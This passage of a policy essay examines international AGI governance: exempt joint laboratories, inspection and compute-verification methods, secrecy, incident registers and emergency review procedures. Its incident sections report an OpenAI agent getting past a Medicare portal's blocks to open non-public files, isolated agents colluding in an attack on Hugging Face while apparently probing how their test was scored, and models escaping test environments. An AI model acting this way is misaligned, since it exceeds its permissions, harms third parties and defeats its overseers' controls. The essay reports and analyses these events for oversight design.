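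Under both Forethought's design and Bostrom's, the American could try to stop the run in a few steps, but would depend mainly on the US government. If the president wanted the run to continue, the American would have to wait for an election or hope that Congress or the company's managers intervened. Under Forethought's design, a Dutch citizen would be better placed than the Kenyan because her prime minister would have access to a kill switch. Without the kill switches, the Dutch representative on the board could only ask for a vote, and would lose it.

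In Bostrom's model, the company and the government would each have substantial power, and either could stop a training run that the other wanted. This is an advantage because it makes dangerous work easier to halt than to start. The advantage is smaller if several companies are racing, since a manager who stops may only let a competitor take the lead.

All these routes depend on citizens knowing about the run. They probably wouldn't know about a run in MAGIC's sealed laboratory, and the scientists who did would risk prison by telling them.

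### Why should anyone be exempt?

People who support a compute cap because nobody can align AGI have to explain why the cap shouldn't also bind the consortium. If the cap is so low that crossing it is clearly harmless, states will want to cross it for their own projects. If crossing it might cause a catastrophe, that risk exists whoever runs the laboratory, and physical security may not contain the resulting AI. A rule without exceptions is also easier to defend than one that exempts a supposedly more responsible group.

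The Atomic Development Authority would have had an exemption too, since it alone would have been allowed to do research on explosives. That made sense for bombs, because a bomb does not pursue goals of its own and most of the danger depended on which government held it. International ownership could have reduced that danger. It could also reduce the risk of AGI being misused, but it does little to prevent loss of control.

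MAGIC's designers can answer that their laboratory would stop unless it could prove its systems safe. This mostly meets the objection if "prove" is taken strictly. Demanding strict proof would amount to a ban, as with Llerena's licences, so MAGIC would stay at the level of existing models and the exemption would hardly matter. But existing models are much more capable than in 2023, and some have since broken out of their test environments, so even the starting point is less safe than it was. If the consortium accepted good test results as proof, the objection would apply in full.

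Forethought answers that a project far ahead of its competitors would have time to pause. Even a few months could be very valuable, because AI systems of roughly human ability could by then do much of the safety research. Forethought suggests that people could control such systems, or pay them, even if they were not perfectly aligned. This might work if the project stopped at that level. But by then it would have carried out larger training runs than anyone else would have attempted, and the draft treaty defines a safe model as one that developers have tested extensively to minimise the risk of losing control. An American government that feared a Chinese breakthrough could also use its majority to skip the pause.

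Bengio argues that some developers will probably evade any rules, so humanity needs a "Plan B". He concedes that nobody yet knows how to build an AI guaranteed to be safe. The laboratories he proposes would therefore risk creating the kind of system they are meant to defend against, at least until their research on safe design succeeds.

An exempt project might still be better than an unrestricted race, but it adds a danger that would not exist under a ban everyone obeyed. Its defenders therefore need to argue that a complete ban would not last, and that states would be more likely to keep to the limits if they shared in the research and its benefits. That is plausible, but MAGIC's designers expect the first benefits to come from narrow systems for particular scientific problems, and many of those systems might not need an exemption. States could set up the joint laboratory for that work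 and for safety research, and decide later, by a separate vote, whether it may ever exceed the limit.

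## How much can be made public without spreading dangerous knowledge?

Citizens can't object to a training run they don't know about or judge an inspector whose reports they never see. But some of the information an AGI regime obtains, above all model weights, would be dangerous in the wrong hands. A description of a training method could help others build something similar, and a report on a laboratory's weak defences could help a thief. Inspectors who visit a data centre that the army also uses may learn what the army can do.

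Secrecy also helps people hide their mistakes. An official who ignored a warning can give the same reason for refusing to publish as one protecting a real secret, and outsiders can't tell which is honest.

### When inspection helps a rival to attack

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states spend so much on weapons, about 2.2% of world output in 2016, when agreed limits would leave both sides better off. They argue that fear of cheating is only part of the reason. A state could prove its honesty by letting its rival inspect everything, but a rival that searches a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. Inspection therefore has to reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

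Their model makes the need for detection precise. Leaving out the discount on future gains, a state will not cheat secretly if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the other side can offer for compliance, and the cheater loses it once the programme becomes known. G is the value of the new weapons compared with being caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

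Suppose that λ is 10%, k is 1 and S is 10. If the weapons are worth 50, the other side must detect about a third of attempts, and if they are worth 100, about 89%. Now suppose that any inspection good enough to detect more than 60% would expose so many other secrets that the inspecting state would be tempted to attack. The two states could then agree to limit the weapons worth 50 but not those worth 100. This is a problem for governing AGI, because the technologies that offer the largest advantage need the most intrusive inspections.

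Iraq, for example, had suspended its programmes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use their findings to overthrow it. The inspections never reassured the world, and Coe and Vaynman think this contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed weaknesses in its forces, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. Governments did limit the building of large warships, which spies could monitor without inspections.

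These cases differ widely in period and weapons, which supports the theory. But the model assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms. An AI inspector might easily mistake an unusual but legal training run for a forbidden one, which would give even honest states another reason to be wary.

### Secrets in a data centre

According to Coe and Vaynman, the conflict is worst when a banned activity resembles a permitted one and when other secrets are kept in the same place. Both are true of data centres. The same chips can train a forbidden model or a weather-forecasting one, and the machines hold model weights, training methods and users' private data. An inspector with free access could copy the weights and methods that the treaty is meant to contain.

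*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares verifying AI agreements with verifying the ban on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because effective inspections might have exposed the biotechnology industry's trade secrets. The great powers accepted this because they doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. They would probably worry more about a rival's secret AGI.

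States can often use satellites and intelligence agencies to find large data centres and their power supplies from outside, so a limit on the size of data centres might work somewhat like the old naval treaties. But the limit would restrict medical research as much as attempts to build AGI, and it wouldn't reveal what the permitted machines were doing. Harack and colleagues doubt that even cyberattacks and spying could give a state reliable, continuing knowledge of all the computations in a rival's data centres.

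Harack and colleagues recommend that governments keep AI machines away from secret military equipment, which could make inspection less threatening. This would not help much with AI inside weapons, where the researchers expect verification to remain limited even after five years of serious work.

### How to prove compliance and keep the model secret

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into four checks. Inspectors need to know that developers' declarations are true, that the declared work follows the rules, that known data centres have done no other large-scale work, and that nobody has hidden a large data centre. A failure in any of these could let a violation through, so the system is roughly as strong as its weakest check. *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, CADE's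 summary of a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, describes a similar aim, which is to confirm independently how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether they tested it properly.

It is easier to confirm these things if nobody has to read the secret files. Suppose a treaty bans certain biological data from training, and China wants to check an American company. During training, approved hardware in the company's data centre converts each file into a short string called a cryptographic commitment. In a simple version, m is the file, r is a random number and the string is

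c = H(m, r),

where H is a function that anyone can calculate but nobody can feasibly reverse. China receives c, which tells it nothing useful about m. Later, the company sends the encrypted file to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and now guard together. Machines there calculate H(m, r) again. If the result is c, the file is the one the company used. The machines then search it for banned data and release only a short answer, such as pass or fail.

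Both countries can inspect the program beforehand to check that it stores and sends nothing else. They can't be as sure of a human inspector, who remembers what she has seen. China might still keep some test questions secret, because a company that knew them could train its model to pass. Harack and colleagues (2026) add in *AI Verification* that a test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge. When a test is secret, the company has to trust that it does only what China claims. Harack and colleagues suggest "meta-evaluations", which would check that a secret test does its declared job, but concede that these may never be perfect.

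Inspectors can check whether the company has declared all its work by comparing the work it reports with the work its machines could have done. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 10,000 chips perform about 10^25 calculations in 30 days. If power meters suggest that the chips were busy all month, but the declared work adds up to only 7 × 10^24 calculations, the company has to explain the other 3 × 10^24. That is three times the level above which Miotti's treaty and the MIRI draft ban training. A lower limit would require more accurate meters.

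Baker and colleagues describe six methods that could support such checks.

| Method | Purpose | What stays hidden | What is not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Record which programs and models the chips ran | Weights, code and data | Designs that rival states can trust; new chips would take several years to spread |
| Devices on the network between chips | Compare the data that chips exchange with the declared work | The data, which sealed machines analyse | Suitable devices and methods of analysis |
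| Power meters and other sensors | Estimate how much work the chips did | The content of the work | Accurate estimates of the power that each kind of job needs |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Let staff report violations | Reports, which stay out of public view | Needs little new technology, but may fail if the few people involved are loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Find inconsistencies in what a developer declares | Matters unrelated to compliance, if the questions are narrow | Depends on whether people can lie convincingly |
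| National intelligence | Look for hidden sites and false declarations | Agencies' sources | Already in use, but other states can hardly check the evidence |

Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install some of the devices outside the chips after as little as several months of concentrated work, partly because these devices don't need the most advanced chip factories. The whole system would take longer. In 2025 they judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could within a few years of serious effort. In April 2026 Harack repeated that a complete system needed a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. The estimate depends on governments and companies paying for the work, so the date will keep moving back if they don't.

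A weaker version already exists. OpenMined, a non-profit, ran a trial with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which the parties inspected the code together and then ran it on data they kept secret from one another. They used confidential computing, a feature of some recent chips that lets a program process data without revealing it to the machine's operators. Harack thinks it is probably good enough for ordinary commercial models and that regulators could use it widely today. But he wouldn't rely on it to protect state secrets from the United States or China, because its designers didn't intend it to withstand a determined great power.

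Baker and colleagues and Harack and colleagues largely agree on this, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, worked on both reports. RAND released its paper before formal peer review. Both reports rely mainly on earlier research and conversations with experts, and no one has tested the most important parts of the system against a hostile state.

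The RAND proposals are also poorly suited to the strictest treaties because they cover only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. At the same chip speed, 2,000 chips running for 90 days would perform about 6 × 10^24 calculations, six times the limit in the MIRI draft. That draft would therefore need more intrusive methods for the smaller training runs it covers. None of these methods could show that a rule makes AI safer, since a model can pass its tests and still be dangerous.

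### Inspectors, member states and the public

A regime can publish most of what citizens need to judge its inspectors while withholding what a terrorist would want. It can report how often inspectors asked for access, who refused, how long decisions took and whether anyone acted on a warning, without naming the model or explaining how to use it.

One possible division looks like this:

| Information | Inspectors | Member states | Public |
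|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, code and training data | Test results from sealed machines | Whether the developer complied | Whether the developer complied, after any urgent danger has passed |
| Locations of large data centres | Full list | Full list | National totals |
| Evidence of a dangerous capability | Full evidence | Enough to protect themselves | That officials issued a warning, at a later date |
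| A security incident | Technical details | Prompt notice if it affects them | Causes and consequences, after repairs |

Governments may be able to tell each other where their data centres are, despite the apparent risk. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Anonymous statistics can be risky when they cover only a few companies. If only five companies train models above some threshold, an announcement that one of their models has failed a biological test gives a thief a short list of targets.

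In Llerena's example of a model that can design bioweapons, officials would warn only those who need to know. If they warned too few, a threatened country might not have time to prepare its hospitals. The countries left out couldn't complain, because they wouldn't know there had been a warning, so somebody would have to review every such decision without waiting for a complaint.

Llerena's organisation has no obvious body to review decisions about whom to warn of a danger. The secretariat would make those decisions with advice from the control board, so neither could judge them impartially. The Economic and Social Council would hear appeals about risk tiers, but it has 54 member governments, too many to share a secret about bioweapons with. States could instead appoint a few people with security clearance who took no part in the original decision. The secretariat would have to give them the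 evidence, the list of those it warned and its reasons. The reviewers could publish their verdict once the danger had passed.

If thieves had already copied a model's weights, the danger might never pass, and the model's name might have to stay secret indefinitely. The public would then have only the reviewers' word that officials had acted properly. Even so, the reviewers could publish how many decisions they examined and how often they disagreed with the secretariat.

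### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files in a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching spending on medicine for an internal OpenAI test, and it found a way in after the portal blocked some of its requests for information. The files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the impact as relatively minor.

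The delay angered the government more than the damage did. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report the breach. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* gives the company's explanation, that it had been "validating and investigating the facts". Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages:

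| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
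| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

The prime minister's office heard about the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI apparently took up to 54 days to find it, then at least 29 more to tell Australia. The news then took nine days to get through the Australian government. A legal deadline for reporting could have shortened the 29 days, but only better monitoring of OpenAI's own agents could have shortened the 54. The last nine days passed partly because there was no obvious person to tell. An international regime could give every company a contact in each country who is on duty at night and at weekends.

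On 18 September the agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides agreed. His team was still checking what the agent had done, which was a fair reason to wait. But the portal had been offline for three days, so publicity could hardly have exposed it to another attack.

The correspondence also contains a small example of the prospect of scrutiny changing behaviour. A member of the responsible minister's staff suggested briefing the AI Safety Institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised". Scrutiny did follow in November, when the minister released the documents to parliament at the request of Senator Fatima Payman, and Australians could see their own government's delays as well as OpenAI's. No parliament could demand an international secretariat's files unless the treaty gave some elected body that right.

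### The Hugging Face inquiries

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began searching its records for other misbehaviour and found the earlier Medicare breach.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended, before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. In late August OpenAI published a technical report, and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own findings. METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them.

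Outsiders can learn a great deal from these findings about how badly the isolation failed, without needing the model's weights or instructions for the attack. The findings show that an investigator can publish something useful about a serious incident within weeks. They are weaker evidence that companies will always allow such publication. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI could not have kept it quiet, and METR has no legal power to enter a laboratory or demand its records. In the Medicare case, the victim hadn't noticed anything, and nobody outside OpenAI could have begun an inquiry before the company sent its email.

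### A register of incidents

On 13 October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to keep a register of significant security incidents and set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks. *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, adds that the signatories want such systems cut off from outside networks at first and placed under independent oversight. They don't think voluntary commitments are enough. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had said a few days earlier that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. But the Act can't give Australia a right to be told by an American company about an attack on an Australian website.

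The register should become public "eventually", according to the news report. Some delay makes sense, because an early entry could lead attackers to an unrepaired weakness. Without a time limit, however, the body could postpone an embarrassing entry indefinitely, and companies and governments would press it to do so. It could publish each entry once the victim had made repairs, or after a fixed number of months, unless independent reviewers agreed to a longer delay. Under such a rule, the Medicare breach could have become public soon after 15 September, while an entry about stolen weights might have to wait for years.

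Companies might report less to a register of security incidents if an entry could lead to a fine or prosecution. The register would also miss a model that could design a pathogen but had never escaped or attacked anyone, so the regime would still need a confidential channel for warnings about such models.

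## Can a regime act fast and still have its decisions reviewed?

When officials are warned that a model can design a pathogen, they have to decide whether to restrict it without knowing whether the warning is right. If they wait, someone may use or copy the model. If they act at once, they will sometimes shut down a harmless product, and its developer will want a way to challenge the decision. Both problems have arisen under the UN's drug treaties for decades, and Llerena takes his procedure for AI from those treaties.

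### How the UN reclassifies a drug

The drug treaties sort substances into lists called schedules, each with its own controls on trade and use. Under the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* (1975), a change to the schedules begins when a state or the World Health Organization (WHO) notifies the UN Secretary-General that a substance may need different controls. The Secretary-General informs the other states and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, and WHO's experts assess how likely people are to abuse the substance and how much harm it does. WHO had 12 such experts in 2018 and convened them about once a year, according to CND Blog (2018), which takes notes on the commission's meetings.

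The commission's 53 governments then vote. They may accept or reject WHO's recommendation but can't replace it with their own, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's guide *Scheduling Procedures under the International Drug Control Conventions* (2020). A simple majority of those voting for or against is enough, and the decision binds each state on the day it receives official notice. For the next 90 days, any state may ask the Economic and Social Council to review the decision. The other states then get 90 days to comment, after which the council can confirm, alter or reverse the decision, though the convention sets no deadline for it to do so. The decision stays in force during the review.

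The 1971 convention on psychotropic substances is slower. A change needs 36 of the commission's 53 votes and takes effect 180 days after the notice, and states have the same 180 days to ask for a review. The commission must accept WHO's medical findings, but it may depart from WHO's recommendation for economic, social or legal reasons.

The 1961 convention also has an emergency procedure. If a substance is not yet on either of the two main schedules, the commission can order every state to apply Schedule I controls to it until the commission decides. Under the 1971 convention, states are only asked to consider doing so.

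The dates for three synthetic drugs that came under international control in 2026 show how long the ordinary procedure takes (CND Blog, 2025; UNODC, *Three NPS placed under international control*, 2026; UNODC, *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force*, 2026).

| Step | Two opioids (1961 convention) | A cannabinoid (1971 convention) |
|---|---|---|
| First report to the UN's early warning system | 2021 and 2023 | 2015 |
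| WHO's experts present their findings | 4 December 2025 | 4 December 2025 |
| The commission announces its decision | 12 March 2026 | 12 March 2026 |
| The Secretary-General notifies states | 29 May 2026 | 29 May 2026 |
| Controls take effect | 29 May 2026 | 25 November 2026 |

The notice went out 78 days after the vote, although the convention doesn't require any wait. The cannabinoid then stayed outside international control for another 180 days. Most of the delay came before the vote, in the years between the first reports and the experts' findings.

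Mistakes can last much longer. States put coca leaf in Schedule I in 1961, after WHO experts had described coca chewing as a form of addiction. WHO has now carried out its first critical review of the leaf in more than 30 years. According to WHO (2026), its experts found that traditional chewing and coca tea don't appear to pose significant public health risks, but they advised keeping the leaf in Schedule I because people can easily and profitably turn it into cocaine. The Transnational Institute (2026), a think tank critical of current drug policy, objects that the experts had never used ease of extraction as a reason to recommend controls on other plants, such as cannabis and khat.

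Since WHO proposed no change, the commission did not vote. The Economic and Social Council reviews only decisions that amend the schedules, so a state that disagreed apparently had no decision to appeal. An AI regime could easily have the same gap. Officials could restrict almost every model whose weights are public on the grounds that anyone with the weights can try to fine-tune it for harmful use. A developer would need some way to reopen the case even if the experts saw no reason to.

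Loosening controls can be slow even when WHO supports it. In January 2019, WHO recommended easing some of the controls on cannabis. The commission postponed the vote more than once, and a United Nations report lists a separate decision on how to conduct the vote. In December 2020, the commission voted 27 to 25 to remove cannabis from the schedule for the most dangerous drugs.

### The faster version for AI

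Llerena's adaptation would let states, their national authorities, the neutral experts and the control board each alert the secretariat to a dangerous model. He sees no strong reason to restrict who may raise an alarm, because he thinks these bodies are unlikely to share frivolous concerns. He may be too trusting of governments whose companies compete with one another.

While the experts assessed the model or chip, the commission of states could provisionally assign it to a risk tier, and every state would have to apply that tier's rules. Llerena takes this from the 1961 convention's emergency procedure. After the assessment, the commission would make its decision. States would apply it provisionally at first, and it would become permanent as soon as reasonably possible, "such as after 90 days". States could then appeal, as under the drug treaties, within a short period whose length he doesn't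 specify.

In the drug treaty, 90 days is the deadline for requesting a review, but here it is when a temporary decision becomes permanent, without anyone having to confirm it. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, emergency changes to the thresholds lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's council approves them.

Llerena also sets no limit on how long a provisional classification may last before the experts report. If the experts were overworked or couldn't agree, a model might stay restricted for a year without a final decision. It is unclear whether a state could appeal during that time, and the developer itself could never appeal.

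### How much changes in 90 days?

The length of tasks AI models can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Four months are about 122 days, so after t days the length has grown by a factor of

2^(t/122).

At that rate, the length of the tasks the best models can do grows by a factor of about 1.7 in 90 days and 2.8 in 180. If they can now do tasks that take a person 12 hours, they will manage 20-hour tasks by the time Llerena's classification becomes permanent and 33-hour tasks by the time a decision under the 1971 convention would take effect.

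Other estimates give slightly slower growth. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put the doubling time for cybersecurity tasks at 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. Two newer models then substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives METR's figure for software tasks as 4.2 months. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the factors would be 1.5 and 2.4, and even with eight months they would be 1.3 and 1.7. AISI's researchers warn against treating any single benchmark as a precise measure of capability, and a model that can work for twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous.

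These figures describe the best models available at each date. A particular model doesn't become 1.7 times more capable while officials discuss it, although users may find new ways to use it. The case for restricting a suspect model at once would hold even if progress stopped, because a thief can copy its weights in far less than 90 days. Growth matters more for the rules that define the tiers. If the strictest tier started at 24-hour tasks, the successors of models that now manage 12-hour tasks would reach it in four months. A new rule that took effect after 180 days would come too late, so the commission would have to write rules for models that don't exist yet.

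Rapid growth in AI capabilities also makes a mistaken ban more harmful. Suppose a laboratory misreads a test and the commission provisionally bans a harmless model that earns $5 million a day. After 90 days, the developer has lost $450 million. Its model was among the best in the world when the ban began, but competitors now sell models that can do tasks 1.7 times as long, so lifting the ban would not bring its customers back.

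Even so, officials could justify acting on weak evidence. Let p be the probability that the warning is right, D the damage that a restriction would then prevent, and C the cost of restricting a harmless model. Restricting the model is worthwhile on average if

pD > (1 − p)C.

If D is $100 billion and C is $450 million, p needs to be only about 0.45%. But if officials acted whenever p was 1%, 99 of every 100 models they restricted would be harmless, and the developers of those 99 would lose about $45 billion in total. If reviewers could clear a harmless model in ten days instead of 90, those developers would lose about $5 billion, and officials could still act just as quickly at the start.

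Fast review is most valuable in a regime that acts on little evidence. It works best when a warning is specific, for example when reviewers can repeat a test that a laboratory misread. Reviewers would find it much harder to dismiss a general fear that a model might escape human control, because nobody can yet show that an advanced model won't.

### Eleven years on a sanctions list

The Security Council's list of suspected supporters of terrorism is probably the best-known case of an international body restricting people first and reviewing the decision later. In 1999 the Council set up a committee of its 15 members to run sanctions against the Taliban, and it later extended the sanctions to people and organisations linked to al-Qaeda. A government proposed a name, and the committee added it unless a member objected within a few days. States then had to freeze the person's money and stop them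 from travelling. The person had no hearing, and in the early years the committee did not publish its reasons.

The committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on 17 October 2001. The European Union froze his assets two days later, using a regulation that already allowed officials to add names. Kadi denied supporting terrorism and sued in the EU's courts. He lost in 2005, when the lower court held that it could hardly review a measure that carried out a Security Council decision.

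In September 2008 the Court of Justice overturned that ruling. It accepted that the EU could freeze Kadi's money without warning him, since a warning would have given him time to move it. But the EU had to tell him the reasons at the time or as soon as possible afterwards, so that he could answer them and a court could check them. The EU had not done so. The judges annulled the measure as it applied to him but kept it in force for up to three months, so that the EU could correct its mistake before he could withdraw the money.

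The EU sent Kadi a summary of the reasons and froze his assets again. The lower court annulled the new measure in 2010, and the Court of Justice upheld that result in 2013. In the Court's view, a listing needs at least one reason that is specific enough to answer and supported by evidence. Several of the reasons given to Kadi were specific, but the EU had produced no evidence for them. Judges could examine secret evidence without showing it to him, but the EU had to give them some evidence to examine.

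In December 2009, after years of criticism and fifteen months after the Court of Justice first ruled, the Security Council created an Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list. After the Ombudsperson's review, the committee removed Kadi in October 2012, almost eleven years after listing him.

An AI regime could face similar challenges. If it ordered European governments to restrict a model and refused to disclose its reasons, a European court might annul the restriction, and the model would go back on sale. A regime that wants its emergency orders to last therefore has a reason to provide its own review, even if safety is its only goal.

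### What the Ombudsperson changed

The Ombudsperson spends four months collecting information from governments, then two months talking to the petitioner and writing a report, and can extend each stage by up to two months. The test is whether there is still a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. At first the committee could remove a name only if all its members agreed. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless all 15 members agree to keep the name on the list or one of them refers the case to the Security Council.

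This reversal greatly increased the Ombudsperson's power. A single government could previously keep a person on the list, but now no government can do so alone without taking the case to the Council. By the early 2020s the committee had removed around 60 people and more than two dozen organisations after such reviews, and well over half of the completed requests had succeeded. The committee never overruled a recommendation for removal in the Ombudsperson's first decade.

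The figures are good evidence that independent review can have practical effects on a body that includes the most powerful states. They are weaker evidence of how many original listings were wrong. People with strong cases may be more likely to apply, and since the Ombudsperson considers whether a listing is justified now, some people removed may have supported al-Qaeda in the past and stopped. The figures also can't show whether any of the removals was a mistake.

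The Ombudsperson's office has clear weaknesses. It covers only one of the Security Council's sanctions lists, and governments may withhold intelligence from it. The Ombudsperson works under a consultant's contract, with less job security than a judge, and the post was vacant for almost a year from August 2017. In its 2013 ruling, the Court of Justice still did not regard the procedure as effective judicial protection.

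The office would also be much too slow for AI. Its reviews take six to ten months before the committee considers the report. If the length of the tasks that the best models can do doubled every four months, it would grow by a factor of 2.8 to 5.7 in that time. An AI regime could borrow the Ombudsperson's independence and the rule that makes recommendations hard to block, but it would need reviewers who were always on duty and could decide within days.

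### When the regime itself does the harm

A review may lift a restriction without compensating anyone for the losses the restriction caused. The regime might also cause other damage, for example if an inspector leaked a model's weights or a faulty monitoring device shut down a data centre that a hospital relied on. Victims would normally sue, but international organisations are usually immune from lawsuits in national courts.

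Immunity is meant to stop a government from using its own courts to harass inspectors who have found something embarrassing. The UN's immunity comes from a 1946 convention and covers every kind of legal process unless the organisation waives it. In return, the convention obliges the UN to provide ways to settle disputes "of a private law character", such as claims over a contract or a road accident.

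The cholera outbreak in Haiti showed how little this can mean for victims. In October 2010, UN peacekeepers from Nepal brought the disease there, and sewage from their camp contaminated a river that many people used. Almost 10,000 people died. Lawyers for about 5,000 victims asked the UN for compensation in 2011. More than a year later, the UN replied that it could not receive the claims because they would involve reviewing political and policy matters. An American court dismissed a lawsuit because the UN had immunity, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2016.

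That December Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised for the UN's role and announced a plan to raise $400 million to fight cholera and support the victims. The plan relied on voluntary contributions, and several years later its trust fund had received only about 5% of that sum. The UN had treated sewage disposal as a matter of policy, and a developer that complained about its risk tier would probably be told that this was a matter of policy too.

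The World Bank offers a better remedy, the Inspection Panel, which its directors created in 1993 after protests against projects such as a dam on the Narmada River in India. Two or more people who believe a Bank project is harming them can ask the panel to investigate whether the Bank has broken its own policies. They don't need their government's support. The panel's three members can never work for the Bank afterwards, which gives them less reason to please its managers. The panel's first case was Arun III, a planned hydroelectric dam in Nepal, and the Bank withdrew from the project in 1995.

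The panel can't award compensation or order the Bank to stop a project. It reports to the Bank's executive directors, who decide what to do. In an AI regime, a similar panel could investigate a leak by inspectors or a pattern of unfair restrictions. It could take complaints from a model's developer and from people who had lost access to the model, but it would be too slow to help a company that needed an answer within a week.

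National courts have reduced some organisations' immunity. In 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled that the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank Group that lends to companies, did not have absolute immunity under American law. Indian fishermen and farmers had sued it over a coal-fired power station it had helped to finance. They later lost anyway, because the lower courts found that their case was mainly about conduct in India. The ruling does not affect the UN, whose immunity rests on its own convention.

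Treaty drafters could avoid this uncertainty by having the regime accept claims before an independent tribunal and pay them from a capped fund. A levy on developers could finance the fund, since they would be the most likely claimants. Without a cap, officials might hesitate to restrict a dangerous model for fear of unlimited claims.

### Administrative law for emergencies

Inside a country, a company that loses its licence can usually demand reasons, put its side of the case and go to court. In *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (2005), the legal scholars Benedict Kingsbury, Nico Krisch and Richard Stewart argued that similar rules were developing for international bodies that regulate people and companies. The bodies they discussed included the sanctions committee. The rules, which they called global administrative law, concern transparency, participation by those affected, reasoned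 decisions, legality and effective review. Their list does not include expiry dates, which belong more to the tradition of emergency powers, where an exceptional measure ends unless somebody renews it.

An emergency body could meet most of these demands, though some only after it had acted.

| Demand | When an emergency order starts | Before the restriction becomes permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | A short statement to the developer, with secret evidence for the reviewers | A full statement that a reviewer can check |
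| Hearing | Within a few days | A proper chance to answer the findings |
| Review | Independent reviewers who can narrow or lift the order | An appeal open to developers as well as states |
| Expiry | The order lapses on a fixed date unless the commission renews it | A new assessment at regular intervals |

Giving reasons takes almost no time, and an official who can't explain in a paragraph why a model is dangerous probably shouldn't be banning it. A hearing before the order is harder to arrange, because a dishonest developer could use the warning to copy and hide the weights, much as a terrorist's banker could move money if warned. The danger is smaller with a cooperative developer, and officials could telephone its engineers before signing the order. Public consultation takes too long for an emergency order and is better suited to the general rules for each tier.

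Expiry dates are the hardest to get right. If an order lapses after 30 days and the commission can renew it only by consensus, the country where the developer is based could end the restrictions on a dangerous model by refusing to agree. If restrictions never lapsed, the commission could leave a harmless model banned for years, as Llerena's rule would allow. A reasonable compromise is to let an ordinary majority renew the order, but only after the experts confirm that the danger remains.

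Reviewers would also have to consider whether a restriction could be restored after they lift it. If they let a developer offer its model from its own servers again, the regime can restore the ban the same day new evidence of danger appears. But if they let the developer publish the model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. A quick decision by two or three reviewers may therefore be enough to let the developer run the model on its own servers, while publication should wait until the appeal is over.

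Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart also recognised that such procedures could favour rich countries, whose companies and campaigners are best placed to use them. An American AI company could have lawyers at a hearing within hours. A small country trying to keep that company's model off its hospital computers might have no expert to send. The reviewers could reduce this imbalance by appointing a paid advocate for people who might be at risk, so that someone other than the developer could answer the regime's case.

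## Which states should decide, and what do the others get?

The United States and China could probably stop most frontier AI development by themselves. Their companies train nearly all of the most capable models, and if Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea joined them, the group would control almost all advanced chips supplied. These six governments might agree on rules within months. But if one laboratory lost control of an AGI, people in Bolivia would be in as much danger as people in California, without having had a say in the risk.

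Secrecy is another reason to keep the group small. If each member has a 1% chance of leaking a secret in a given year, and the leaks are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of n members leaks it is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

The calculated chance of a leak is 2% for two members, 30% for 35 and 86% for all 193 members of the United Nations, but this assumes that every member holds the secret. Inspectors can tell a government that a developer complied without giving that government access to the model, so the risk of leaks is a better reason to limit who sees the weights than to limit who votes.

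### Two powers, a coalition or everyone

The case for letting only the United States and China decide is that no limit on AI would work if either refused to join. Each additional government with a veto could delay an urgent decision, and most would add little power to enforce one. Even two governments struggle to agree. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the two countries' September summit may be close to the most their relationship allows.

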